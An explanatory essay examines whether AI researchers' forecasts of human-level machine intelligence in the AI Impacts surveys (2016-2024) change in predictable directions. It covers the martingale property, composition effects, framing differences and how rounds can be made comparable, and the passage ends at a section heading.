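# Testing Whether AI Researchers Update Their Timeline Forecasts Rationally, When Each Survey Asks Different People

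## The AI Impacts surveys and what rational updating requires

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, researchers who publish at the leading artificial intelligence venues estimate when machines will reach and surpass human abilities. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its best-known result is the year by which the researchers' pooled answers give machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey, and it never moved later from one survey to the next.

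Forecasts should change when news comes in, so changes are suspicious only when they are predictable. A careful forecaster already accounts for everything she can foresee, so only surprises change her forecast, and a surprise may move it either way. Predictable updating means making revisions whose average direction the forecaster could have foreseen from what she already knew. If AI researchers update this way, a reader of their surveys has reason to assume a date earlier than the one they give, because the next revision will probably go in the same direction as the last. However, AI Impacts drew a new sample of researchers for each round, so the survey average can change even if no respondent has changed her mind.

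### Four rounds

The numbers of respondents in the table come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates for the first three rounds come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the 2023 round. The dates for December 2024 come from a report on the latest results by the Hungarian business news site Portfolio (2026). HLMI (high-level machine intelligence) and FAOL (full automation of labour) are two descriptions of the point at which machines surpass human workers.

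| Round | Where respondents had published | Respondents | Year of 50% chance, HLMI | Year of 50% chance, FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | 2061 | later than 2116 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | 2060 (first reported as 2059) | 2164 |
| October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | the same six | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, by thirteen between 2022 and 2023, and by five between 2023 and 2024. The first interval was six years. AI Impacts puts the second at fourteen months, and the third, from October 2023 to December 2024, was about as long. The one-year move is no larger than the shift in the 2022 figure from 2059 to 2060 that Grace and colleagues attribute to small changes to their code and better data cleaning.

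Portfolio notes that the 50% date was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away at the end of 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are due to the passage of time. A researcher who predicted 2061 throughout would have answered "45 years" in 2016 and "37 years" in 2024 without revising her forecast. The other 19 years come from the date itself moving earlier, and only that shift bears on whether anyone changed their mind.

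Other forecasts in the 2023 survey moved less, or moved later. The date by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance moved only two years earlier, from 2029 to 2027. For FAOL, the 2023 respondents gave an earlier 50% date than the 2016 respondents but a later 10% date. AI Impacts also asked about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment site from scratch, 32 of which were also in the 2022 survey. The dates for those 32 tasks moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Researchers expected most of these tasks within a decade, which left little room for the dates to move earlier, but the average shift was still much smaller than the thirteen-year shift in the 50% date for HLMI.

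Few of the researchers AI Impacts contacted have answered. For the December 2024 round, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023, and 2,052 (10%) replied. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580. A reader commenting under Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, put the 2023 round's response rate at 15% and therefore doubted that the answers could represent the field. The journal version of the 2023 paper, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, is somewhat reassuring because most of the groups it compared had responded at similar rates. But the comparison could not include opinions about AI timelines, which are unknown for people who never replied.

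### What the researchers were asked

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all of its questions are identical to those of 2016 and 2022. The question behind the headline date defines HLMI as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asks respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is intrinsically an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. It also asks them to consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone has adopted them, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

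Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers. Here too the question concerns feasibility and excludes jobs for which being human is an intrinsic advantage.

Researchers put FAOL 56 years after HLMI in the December 2024 round, and more than sixty years after it in each earlier round, although the two definitions suggest similar dates. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or come close. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the gap exists, but they point to differences in how the survey presents the questions. Only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume undisrupted science, and the FAOL question follows questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Thinking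 about particular jobs may make full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have had adoption in mind despite the instruction.

When forecasts are compared over time, a change in a question's wording can look like a change in opinion. Summaries of the surveys have already blurred the definitions. In its account of the 2023 survey, the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes HLMI as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is a much lower bar than the one in AI Impacts' question, and a researcher could give it a date decades earlier without contradicting themselves.

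### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, not a full probability curve. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to one of two framings, which they keep throughout the questionnaire. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the questionnaire supplies the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and the respondent says how many years it will take for the milestone to become that likely. In the fixed-years framing, it supplies the years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years from now, and the respondent gives a probability for each. The two framings should give the same results because they ask for points on the same curve, but the fixed-years framing has produced later dates whenever AI Impacts has compared them.

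The analysts then fit a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, to each person's three points. The curve starts at zero probability today and climbs towards 100%, and its form depends on two numbers, the shape and the scale. With a shape of one, the event is equally likely to happen in any year, given that it has not happened yet. With a larger shape, that yearly chance starts low and grows. The scale stretches the curve over more or fewer years. Two adjustable numbers generally cannot match three points exactly, so the fitted curve only approximates the respondent's answers. It also implies that the event will eventually happen, which the respondent may not believe. A researcher who gives HLMI a 40% chance within fifty years and thinks it may well never happen still receives a curve that approaches 100%.

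Once every respondent has a curve, the analysts average the curves. For each future year they take the probability that each person's curve assigns to HLMI having arrived by then, and compute the mean:

average probability by year *t* = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

where F₁ is the curve of respondent number one and N is the number of respondents. They give the two framings equal weight. The result is the aggregate forecast, and the year at which it crosses 50% is the headline date.

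That aggregate date can differ from the typical researcher's date. Suppose there are only two respondents. Ann thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years and an 80% chance within 20. Ben gives it a 20% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 60. At 20 years their average probability is 50%, so the aggregate date is 20 years away. The mean of their individual 50% dates is 35 years away, and neither person's 50% date is 20 years away. If Ben raises his 20-year probability to 30% but keeps his 50% date, the average at 20 years becomes 55% and the aggregate date moves earlier, even though neither person's 50% date has changed.

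The 2016 FAOL results show how much the choice of summary matters. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that round, lists the median answers as a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 200. The 50% answer corresponds to 2116, the same date that the averaged curve gave in 2023, but the match is a coincidence because the two dates come from different measures. On the averaged curve alone, the 2016 date was later than 2116, as the table shows, so the FAOL forecast moved earlier between 2016 and 2023.

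### What rational updating asks of a person

A researcher is being inconsistent if she puts the probability of HLMI by 2047 at 40% but expects to put it at 60% next year, after another round of model releases. The 60% is her current best guess about where the evidence will leave her. If she trusts that guess, she should already be at 60%, and otherwise she should not expect to be there next year.

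"Expects" here means the average over the ways the year might go, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is. A researcher who gives an event a 60% probability today may think it equally likely that a good year for AI will raise her to 80% and that a disappointing one will lower her to 40%. She is almost certain to change her forecast, but the average of her possible future probabilities is still 60%. A rational forecaster's expected future probability for an event equals her present one, which statisticians call the martingale property.

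A violation of this requirement shows only as a tendency, over many occasions, for a forecaster to revise in a direction she could have anticipated. A single large revision can be justified by a startling result, and a single revision towards earlier dates doesn't show a violation, because she may have thought the opposite revision just as likely. Meeting the requirement also doesn't make a forecast accurate. Someone who gives HLMI by 2047 a probability of 2% may update correctly on every new piece of evidence and still be badly wrong because she started from a poor position.

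This requirement applies to one person's forecasts over time. The average is taken over the forecasts she might later hold, weighted by how likely she considers each one given what she knows now. It does not constrain how one person's forecast relates to another's. If a researcher in Toronto gave HLMI by 2047 a 40% chance in 2022, and a researcher in Seoul gave it 60% in 2023, the 20-point difference is a disagreement between them, and neither has revised a forecast. Both may have been updating rationally for years.

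A survey's average forecast can change even if no researcher changes their mind. Suppose half of all researchers give an event a 20% probability, the other half give it 60%, and none of them ever updates. A sample drawn equally from both groups averages 40%. If three-quarters of the next sample happens to come from the 60% group, the average rises to 50%, and the field appears to have become more confident. This is a composition effect, a change in a survey average caused by different people answering. The average can also stay the same while everyone updates badly, for example if half the field's forecasts drift predictably upwards and the other half's drift predictably downwards by the same amount.

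### New people each time

Survey researchers can put the same questions to a new sample of people each time (a repeated cross-section) or to the same people at several dates (a panel). Both designs can show how the average answer moves, and a cross-section often describes the current population better because a fresh sample includes newcomers whom an ageing panel would miss. But the martingale property constrains revisions, meaning changes in one person's probability for the same event between two dates, and only a panel records those.

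The AI Impacts series is a repeated cross-section. Some researchers publish at NeurIPS or ICML every year, so some people may well have answered more than once, but they can't be identified from the published data. In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts (2022) promised respondents that their answers would be anonymous in the released dataset. The 2016 respondents are a partial exception, because a separate study went back to some of them in 2019.

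The Forecasting Research Institute does run a panel on AI forecasts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its report on the spring 2026 wave is titled *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. "Update" can be meant literally in a panel, because when the institute repeats a question, it can compare a member's new answer with their old one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the institute's panel and the AI Impacts rounds together as examples of one method. That grouping does no harm to a reader who wants to know what experts currently think, but it is misleading about how they came to think it.

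The surveys' statistics have the same limit. Grace and colleagues tested whether the fall in the FAOL date from 2164 to 2116 might be due to chance, using the respondents who had received the fixed-probabilities framing. They found a p-value of 0.0052, meaning that a difference at least that large would rarely arise if the two groups of researchers held the same views. This is good evidence that the 2023 respondents differed in opinion from the 2022 respondents, but they could have differed even if no individual had changed her view, because the two samples may have drawn on different parts of the field. This is a real possibility, since AI Impacts went from two publication venues to six that year.

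Across four surveys, the forecast date for human-level machines moved earlier three times in a row, by nineteen years in total. AI Impacts surveyed a different group of researchers each time and never observed an individual revising a forecast, although the results look very much like those of people who keep underestimating how much earlier their own forecasts will become.

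## Choose a quantity that rational revisions leave unchanged on average

The surveys' headline date for HLMI is a poor number for testing whether researchers update rationally, because a rational forecaster can expect her 50% date to move and can sometimes foresee which way. She should, however, expect her probability that a particular event will have happened by a particular date to stay the same on average.

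### The derivation

A researcher answers the survey in October 2023, and P(A) is her probability for the statement A, "HLMI exists by the end of 2047". Before the next round she will learn something new, for example that companies have released startling models or that progress has stalled. We label the possible forms of this news x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, defined so that exactly one of them will occur.

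1. P(A) = P(A and x₁) + P(A and x₂) + … Exactly one form of news will occur, so the ways in which A could be true divide among them with no overlap and nothing left over.
2. P(A and x₁) = P(x₁) × P(A | x₁), and likewise for the other forms. This is the definition of a conditional probability, where P(A | x₁) means the probability of A given x₁.
3. If x₁ occurs and she follows Bayes' rule, her new probability for A is P(A | x₁).
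4. Therefore P(A) = P(x₁) × (her new probability after x₁) + P(x₂) × (her new probability after x₂) + …

The right-hand side of the last line is her expected future probability, and it equals her present one.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) derives the result from the law of iterated expectations, which holds that averaging conditional averages gives the overall average. Let 1_A equal 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false, so that its average is the probability of A. If X is the news, the law gives E[E(1_A | X)] = E(1_A). The left side is the expected future probability of A, and the right side is its present probability.

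In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers the case where a piece of evidence either turns up or does not. He argues that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction must be balanced by a low chance of strong evidence in the other. A researcher at 40% may think it 90% likely that the coming year will be mildly encouraging and raise her to 42%. She must then think that a disappointing year would drop her to 22%, because 0.9 × 42 + 0.1 × 22 = 40. If every interval between survey rounds were like that, she would have a 73% chance of revising upwards three times in a row. Three moves in the same direction, all that the AI Impacts series contains, are therefore weak evidence of irrational updating unless they are also large.

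### Why the median year fails

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, call a distribution of possible future beliefs "Bayes plausible" if its average equals the present belief. They prove that Bayesian rationality imposes no other restriction, since every such distribution can result from some source of news. Rational revisions therefore leave the average belief unchanged, but they can change how likely someone is to make a decision that depends on the belief crossing a threshold.

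Their example is a judge who thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no further evidence, she always acquits. A prosecutor then designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminating report comes up 60% of the time and raises the judge's probability of guilt to 50%, so she convicts. The other 40% of the time, she learns that the defendant is innocent. Her average belief is still 30%, but her conviction rate rises from zero to 60%, as she knew it would before seeing the report.

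A median year depends on a threshold in the same way, because it is the first year by which the forecaster's probability reaches 50%. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 45% chance of arriving in 2035 and a 55% chance of arriving in 2065. Her median is 2065. The coming year's news is equally likely to raise the 2035 probability to 55% or lower it to 35%. Her median becomes 2035 in the first case and stays at 2065 in the second.

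| | Probability of HLMI by 2050 | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 45% | 2065 |
| After encouraging news | 55% | 2035 |
| After discouraging news | 35% | 2065 |
| Average after the news | 45% | 2050 |

She rationally expects her median to move earlier by fifteen years. If she had started with 55% on 2035, and the news could have moved that probability ten percentage points either way, she would have expected her median to move later by fifteen years.

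The same problem arises when there are more than two possible dates. Kolotilin and Wolitzky (2024), in *Distributions of Posterior Quantiles via Matching*, work out every distribution of future medians that some source of news could produce. If a researcher spreads her probability evenly from 2030 to 2070, her median is 2050, but their theorem implies that the average of her possible next medians can lie almost anywhere between 2040 and 2060, depending on what kind of news is coming.

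To get close to 2040, the news would have to be very unusual. About 98 times in 100 it would leave two candidate years twenty years apart, such as 2035 and 2055, with 51% on the earlier one, making that year her median. In the remaining cases it would leave a single year after 2050. Her average probability of HLMI by 2050 would still be 50%. Real news is unlikely to be so lopsided, and the theorem gives only the outer limits, not how far medians usually drift.

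The theorem also covers the 10% year, which on the same evenly spread curve is 2034. Her expected next 10% year can lie anywhere from about 2032 to 2052, so it has far more room to move later than earlier. Learning tends to move it later. If she found out the exact arrival date, her 10%, 50% and 90% years would all become that date, which on average is 2050. On average, her 10% year would move sixteen years later and her 90% year sixteen years earlier. Between 2016 and 2023, the FAOL forecast showed part of this pattern, as its 10% date moved later and its 50% date moved earlier. A curve that narrows as people learn would show these shifts, but a change of respondents might also cause them.

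Unlike the median, the mean year stays the same on average under rational revisions, because the law of iterated expectations applies to the average of any quantity. In the two-date example, the mean is 2051.5 now and becomes either 2048.5 or 2054.5, which average 2051.5. However, a researcher who thinks HLMI may never arrive has no mean year, and three points on a curve give little information about the distant dates that affect the mean most.

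Statisticians face the same problem when they simulate future data. *Finite-horizon quantile martingale posteriors* (2026) studies a procedure that draws each new observation from the current estimate and then updates the estimate. The estimated distribution is a martingale, but its quantiles, including the median, drift.

Much of the record on AI timelines consists of medians. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, traces two of its forecasters' views back to 2018. It uses their median arrival dates for artificial general intelligence because it has the most past data on medians. These are real revisions by the same people, but medians alone are not enough to check whether the revisions average to zero.

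### Why "within twenty years" fails

Asking for a probability does not solve the problem if the deadline changes between surveys. The fixed-years questions used by Grace and colleagues count years from the date of each survey, so "within 20 years" referred to different events for different respondents: by 2036 for someone answering in 2016, and by 2044 for someone answering in 2024.

Suppose a researcher gives HLMI no chance of arriving before 2026 and assigns two percentage points of probability to each year from 2026 to 2075. Asked in 2016 for the chance of HLMI within twenty years, she answers 22%, which covers the eleven years from 2026 to 2036. Asked again in 2024, with the same beliefs, she answers 38%, because the question now covers nineteen of those years. An analyst might conclude from the 16-point rise that she had come to expect HLMI sooner.

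Her probability for 2036 has not changed. The derivation requires A to be the same statement before and after the news, and Yudkowsky writes that nobody can expect to become more confident, on average, in "a fixed proposition". A forecast for a fixed calendar date meets that condition. A forecaster should still lower her probability a little when years pass without HLMI, but the absence of HLMI is itself news, and her expected revision already allows for it.

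### From one forecaster to a group

If a hundred researchers each give a probability for HLMI by 2047, the change in their average is the average of their hundred changes. So if each researcher's change has an expected value of zero, the change in the average does too. This holds for the arithmetic mean of a fixed group, but not for the median.

For example, three researchers might give an event probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60%, so the median is 40%. Good and bad news are equally likely. Good news would move the first researcher to 40% and the third to 90%, bad news would move them to 0% and 30%, and the second would stay at 40% either way. Each researcher's expected revision is zero, but the median would be 40% after good news and 30% after bad news, so its expected value is 35%.

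Rational revisions can change the year at which the mean curve crosses 50%, even on average, for the same reason they can change one person's median. The flatter the curve is at the crossing, the further a given change in probability moves that year. In the 2023 results, the average probability of HLMI rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or two points a year. The FAOL curve makes the same rise between 2037 and 2116, or about half a point a year. At those rates, a four-point revision moves the HLMI date by two years and the FAOL date by eight, which helps explain why the FAOL date fell by 48 years in a round when the HLMI date fell by 13.

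Most such curves also flatten as they rise. Suppose the mean curve climbs two points a year just before its crossing in 2047 and one point a year just after. If news raises the whole curve by four points, the crossing moves two years earlier. If news lowers it by four points, the crossing moves four years later. If both are equally likely, the crossing moves one year later on average, which is a small shift in the opposite direction from the surveys. This flaw in the median is a good reason to test something else, but on a smooth curve like this one it does not explain a thirteen-year fall well.

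Even for average probabilities at a fixed date, the expected revision is zero under the respondents' own beliefs. They weight each possible piece of news by how likely they think it is, while an analyst sees only the news that actually arrives. Over many occasions, the average revision the analyst sees will match the respondents' expectation only if their prior, meaning the probabilities they start with, is well calibrated about news as well as about HLMI. For example, years with the kinds of news they call 30% likely must occur about 30% of the time.

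*The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) shows how much depends on this assumption. In its example, a large group of people all start at 50% on some statement. After the news, a quarter of them have risen to 80% and the rest have become certain the statement is true. The average has risen from 50% to 95%, and nobody has moved down. Yet all of them may have followed Bayes' rule. This is possible if each had given a probability of about 31% to news that would raise them to 80%, 25% to news that would prove the statement true, and 44% to news that would prove it false. Nobody received the third kind of news, but because each person had allowed for it, their expected revision was zero (0.31 × 80% + 0.25 × 100% + 0.44 × 0% is 50%, apart from rounding).

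Molavi proves that Bayesian updating implies the martingale property in the observed averages only if people have correct beliefs about the distribution of news. Without that assumption, when there are finitely many possible states of the world and people give each some chance, any set of later beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule. In the updated paper, *Misspecified Bayesianism* (2025), Molavi therefore doubts that researchers can test Bayesian updating in many settings.

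AI researchers could easily have been in the same position as Molavi's group. If most of them in 2022 thought there was a substantial chance that progress would slow, and it did not, then in 2023 nearly all of them should have revised towards earlier dates. The shift in their average would then be due to a mistaken prior they shared about the pace of AI, not to faulty updating. A shared mistake may matter as much as bad reasoning to a reader deciding how far to trust the next forecast, but it calls for a different remedy.

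Respondents may have different priors, in which case their average forecast can be expected to change even if each of them updates rationally. Suppose an optimist thinks it 80% likely that today's methods will lead to HLMI by 2047, a sceptic thinks it 20% likely, and an experiment will settle the question. The optimist expects both of their forecasts to average 80% afterwards, while the sceptic expects both to average 20%. Each therefore expects no change on average in her own forecast, but does expect the other's to move towards hers. If the optimist's probability is correct, the average of the two forecasts will rise from 50% to 80% in expectation.

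Economists have studied the same gap between what one person expects of herself and what another expects of her. In a model from Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, a politician runs a policy trial, hoping the results will make a bureaucrat work harder. If the two start with the same beliefs, and each increase in the bureaucrat's optimism adds less effort than the last, no trial raises the bureaucrat's effort on average. If their starting beliefs differ, a trial can raise the effort the politician expects, because the politician may think the results will make the bureaucrat more optimistic.

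An analyst who finds that average probabilities move predictably has therefore rejected the joint hypothesis that respondents update by Bayes' rule and share a well-calibrated prior. The analyst cannot tell from the data alone which part is false. Differences in what respondents know raise other questions but do not remove this ambiguity.

### News that nobody foresaw

The derivation began by listing every form the news could take, and some critics doubt people can do this. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) calls the ideal Bayesian reasoner a "methodological fiction" because she must start with a prior that covers every alternative anyone could consider. If the truth lies outside her prior, she can never reach it by updating, yet she remains certain she will converge on it and gives zero probability to data that would show otherwise.

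*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) considers someone who learns something she had never assigned a probability to. An observer can't check whether she applied Bayes' rule, because the rule needs that earlier probability. The paper proposes a weaker test with two requirements. Events she had given zero probability must still have zero probability, and events that lie wholly inside what she learned must not become less likely, either absolutely or relative to other events. If her earlier beliefs placed no limits on the probability of what she learned, only the first requirement remains.

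This is a problem for AI forecasts. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and researchers may never have considered the possibility of a system quite like either. It would be odd to fault a forecaster for failing to average over events she could not describe.

She can still give some probability to "a surprise that makes HLMI look closer" without knowing what the surprise will be. The objection is stronger for one unforeseen event than for a series of them. Someone whose forecasts have been moved in the same direction by surprises for years should have allowed for that pattern, at least if she regards earlier surprises as a guide to later ones. The martingale property is therefore still a reasonable standard for repeated forecasts, though a weak basis for criticising anyone's response to a single extraordinary year.

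### Which published numbers qualify

An analyst can test a published number for predictable updating if it is the mean of respondents' probabilities that one event will happen by one calendar date, and if the same event and date are available in both rounds. Many familiar numbers do not meet both conditions.

| Published number | Example | Suitable for the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Year at which the mean curve reaches a given probability | HLMI: 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, in the 2023 round | No, the expected year can drift |
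| Probability within a number of years | Answers about the next 20 years | No, the target date moves |
| Median respondent's year | 2030, for AI succeeding 80% of the time at software tasks that take experts eight hours or more | No, it is a median twice over |
| Median respondent's estimate of a quantity at a fixed date | 3.4 hours, for the longest software tasks at which AI will succeed 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | No, although the date is fixed |
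| Mean probability by a calendar year | Probability of HLMI by 2047 in each round | Yes |

The examples in the third and fourth rows are expert forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its headline figures would need converting before use in this test.

The event must also keep the conditions in the survey question, such as the HLMI question's assumption that science continues without disruption. The martingale property holds for a conditional probability as long as the analyst also assumes the condition when averaging over possible news. A forecaster who came to fear a war or a pandemic might change her unconditional forecast a great deal without changing her answer to the survey question.

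The published HLMI dates show the direction of the change. In the 2022 round, the mean curve reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060, so the average probability of HLMI by 2047 was between 10% and 50%. In the 2023 round, it was 50%. The average for that date therefore rose by up to 40 points, but a test needs the actual size of the rise, which an analyst can get only from the curves.

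## Make the survey rounds comparable

The survey rounds used slightly different questionnaires, and AI Impacts processed the answers with slightly different code. To compare the average probability of HLMI by 2047 across rounds, an analyst first matches the wording, then the mix of framings. She then cleans every round by the same rule, aggregates the answers with the same method, and reads all the curves at the same calendar date. Some of these choices hardly affect the result, and others shift it by as much as a real change of opinion would.

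### Match the wording

HLMI and FAOL show how much wording alone can change a forecast. The definitions describe nearly the same event, and AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of the two questions, yet the 50% dates in the 2023 round were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may picture physical work when they think about occupations but not tasks.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and merges the answers, because readers tend to remember a single number. He found seven articles that quoted either forecast from the 2023 survey. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

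Comparisons over time that merge the HLMI and FAOL forecasts depend on how the two are weighted. In the 2023 round, the average probability by 2047 was 50% for HLMI and roughly 17% for FAOL, interpolating between 10% by 2037 and 20% by 2051. Equal weights give a merged probability of 34%, while weighting by the number of answers (1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL) gives 40%. Merging also hides that the two forecasts moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022. The HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later, from 2136 to 2164. The 2136 date comes from the journal version of the paper by Grace and colleagues; their preprint gave 2138. An analyst testing for predictable updating should keep the two series separate.

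Surveys that use the same label may define it differently. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the researchers who ran a follow-up survey in 2019 reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so its results cannot serve as an extra point in the HLMI series. AI Impacts also made minor edits to the task descriptions between 2016 and 2022 to keep them accurate. Those edits need checking because 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 questionnaire now have later dates than they had then, which contradicts the headline result. The 32 tasks that the 2022 and 2023 rounds share have identical wording, but AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions between those rounds.

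In the fixed-years framing, the HLMI question covers 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, while the other timing questions cover 10, 20 and 50. The 40 got into an early questionnaire by accident, and AI Impacts kept it so that the rounds would match. The mistake is better left in place, since it does little harm to comparisons of HLMI forecasts over time, but it is one more difference between HLMI and FAOL.

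AI Impacts used a safer method when it changed a question on AI safety research in 2023. Half of the respondents to that question saw the old list of examples, and the other half saw a list with one addition. The two groups' answers did not differ detectably (p = 0.564), so the analysts combined them. If the answers had differed, the analysts could still have compared the half who saw the old wording with the 2022 respondents.

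### Match the mix of framings

In the 2023 round, respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities framing and 34 years away in the fixed-years framing. The gap appears in the other questions too. For the job of retail salesperson, Adamczewski found that the median answer in the fixed-years framing was a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing gave an earlier date for a 50% chance.

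The gap between the framings is 17 years, so moving ten percentage points of the sample from one to the other would shift the HLMI date by roughly 1.7 years. AI Impacts assigns the framings at random in equal proportions, but chance and data cleaning can leave the groups unequal. With only 259 HLMI answers in 2016, an imbalance of three points would be unremarkable and would shift the date by about half a year. This is a good reason to average each framing separately and then give the two averages equal weight, as Grace and colleagues do. Otherwise, the one-year move between 2016 and 2022 could partly result from unequal group sizes.

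The thirteen-year move between 2022 and 2023 is far too large to be explained by a change in the mix of framings. Each ten-point shift in the mix moves the date by 1.7 years, so a thirteen-year move would need a shift of about 76 points. Even if every 2023 respondent had received the fixed-years framing, the HLMI date would have been about 2057, still earlier than the combined 2022 date of 2060.

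Comparing respondents within one framing removes the problem. Grace and colleagues did this for the fixed-probabilities group, using a test that compares averages after discarding the most extreme answers at both ends. The average time until a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12.5 years between 2022 and 2023 (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years). If they used the answers as respondents gave them, in years from the survey date, a little over one year of that drop is the time that passed between the rounds.

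The framing gap can also be measured in probability. The 2023 fixed-years group gave HLMI an average chance of 34.7% by 2043 and 54.6% by 2063, which implies about 39% by 2047. The combined average for 2047 is 50%, so the fixed-probabilities group must average about 61%. A ten-point change in the share of respondents in each group therefore moves the combined average by about two points.

### Clean every round by the same rule

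Some respondents give impossible answers, such as a probability that falls as the deadline moves further away. The analysts discard these, along with incomplete and non-numerical answers. They also discard sets of three probabilities that add up to 100% if the same person gave falling probabilities elsewhere, because that person probably thought the question asked for shares of a whole. This last rule can only remove people from the fixed-years framing, which produces later dates, because the fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% in the other framing add up to 150%.

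Cleaning removed about 4% of the answers to timing questions in 2022 and nearly 8% in 2023, according to the counts in the journal version of the paper. The counts do not show why the share rose. If the people whose answers were removed would have given unusually early or late dates, part of the change between the rounds comes from the higher removal rate.

An answer of "never" is harder to handle because it is meaningful. In 2022 the analysts replaced it with the longest time any other respondent gave, and in 2023 with 100 million years. Grace and colleagues report that their 2023 results did not depend on the exact number. This is expected when curves are averaged, because a person who answers "never" contributes a probability close to zero for this century under either rule.

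Other respondents typed a date where the question asked for a number of years, writing 2033 when they meant ten. Taken literally, that answer would put the event in the forty-first century. The analysts treat any number between 2000 and 3000 as a date and subtract the survey year. This would misread a genuine answer of 2,500 years as 477, but that hardly matters for a forecast about 2047.

One respondent can change an average probability by at most one divided by the number of respondents, which is half a percentage point for FAOL in 2022, with 202 answers. The average curve for FAOL rose by only about a third of a point per year between 2050 and 2164, so one person switching from "impossible" to "certain" could move the 50% date by more than a year. Probabilities at a fixed date are much less sensitive to cleaning, which is another reason to use them.

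The practical solution is to rerun the older rounds through the current script. AI Impacts did this for 2022, and the HLMI date moved from 2059 to 2060. Grace and colleagues' published counts for 2016 cover all responses, not only valid ones, so that round needs to be rerun too before an analyst compares small changes.

### Aggregate with one method

Averaging respondents' years instead of their probabilities produces nonsense. In the 2023 fixed-probabilities group, the median time until a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, but the mean in Adamczewski's table is about 457,000 years. The analysts coded "never" as 100 million years, so about one such answer in every 200 would be enough to produce that mean.

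The realistic alternative to the mean of the probabilities is their median, and the two can differ widely. In the 2023 fixed-years group, the mean probability of FAOL within 50 years was 25% and the median was 10%. For HLMI within 20 years, the mean was 35% and the median was 30%. Adamczewski finds that the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, so which method gives the earlier forecast depends on the date.

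Adamczewski uses the median for his headline figure, but has very low confidence that this is an improvement. The median is the wrong choice for testing updating, because the median probability can be expected to drift even when every individual is rational. The problem is severe for FAOL, where Adamczewski finds that many respondents' curves for 2080 and 2100 are near zero and many are near one, with few between. If 51 of 100 respondents were near zero and 49 near one, the median would be near zero. If two respondents then moved from near zero to near one, the median would rise almost to one, while the mean would rise by about two percentage points.

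Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the lower forecast falls to 0.1%, the arithmetic mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. The geometric mean fails on the survey data because many curves reach zero or one, and a single such curve can determine the result. Even without that problem, it can change on average when every forecaster revises rationally, so the arithmetic mean of probabilities is the better choice.

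Poor curve fits seem to have little effect on the average forecast. The survey analysts choose each gamma curve by minimising the squared gap between the fitted and the stated probabilities. When the curve cannot match all three points, this method tends to match two and ignore the third. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. He thinks more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. Yet when he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the average curve hardly changed.

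Changing the software can still shift the 50% date where the curve is flat. When Adamczewski applies the original choices to the 2023 data, his table gives a 50% date of 2110 for FAOL, six years earlier than the published 2116. His HLMI date is 2047, the same as the published one. AI Impacts planned to use his code for later rounds. If it did so for December 2024, that round's FAOL date of 2098 should be compared with 2110, and the date has fallen by 12 years since 2023, not 18.

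### Read every curve at the same calendar date

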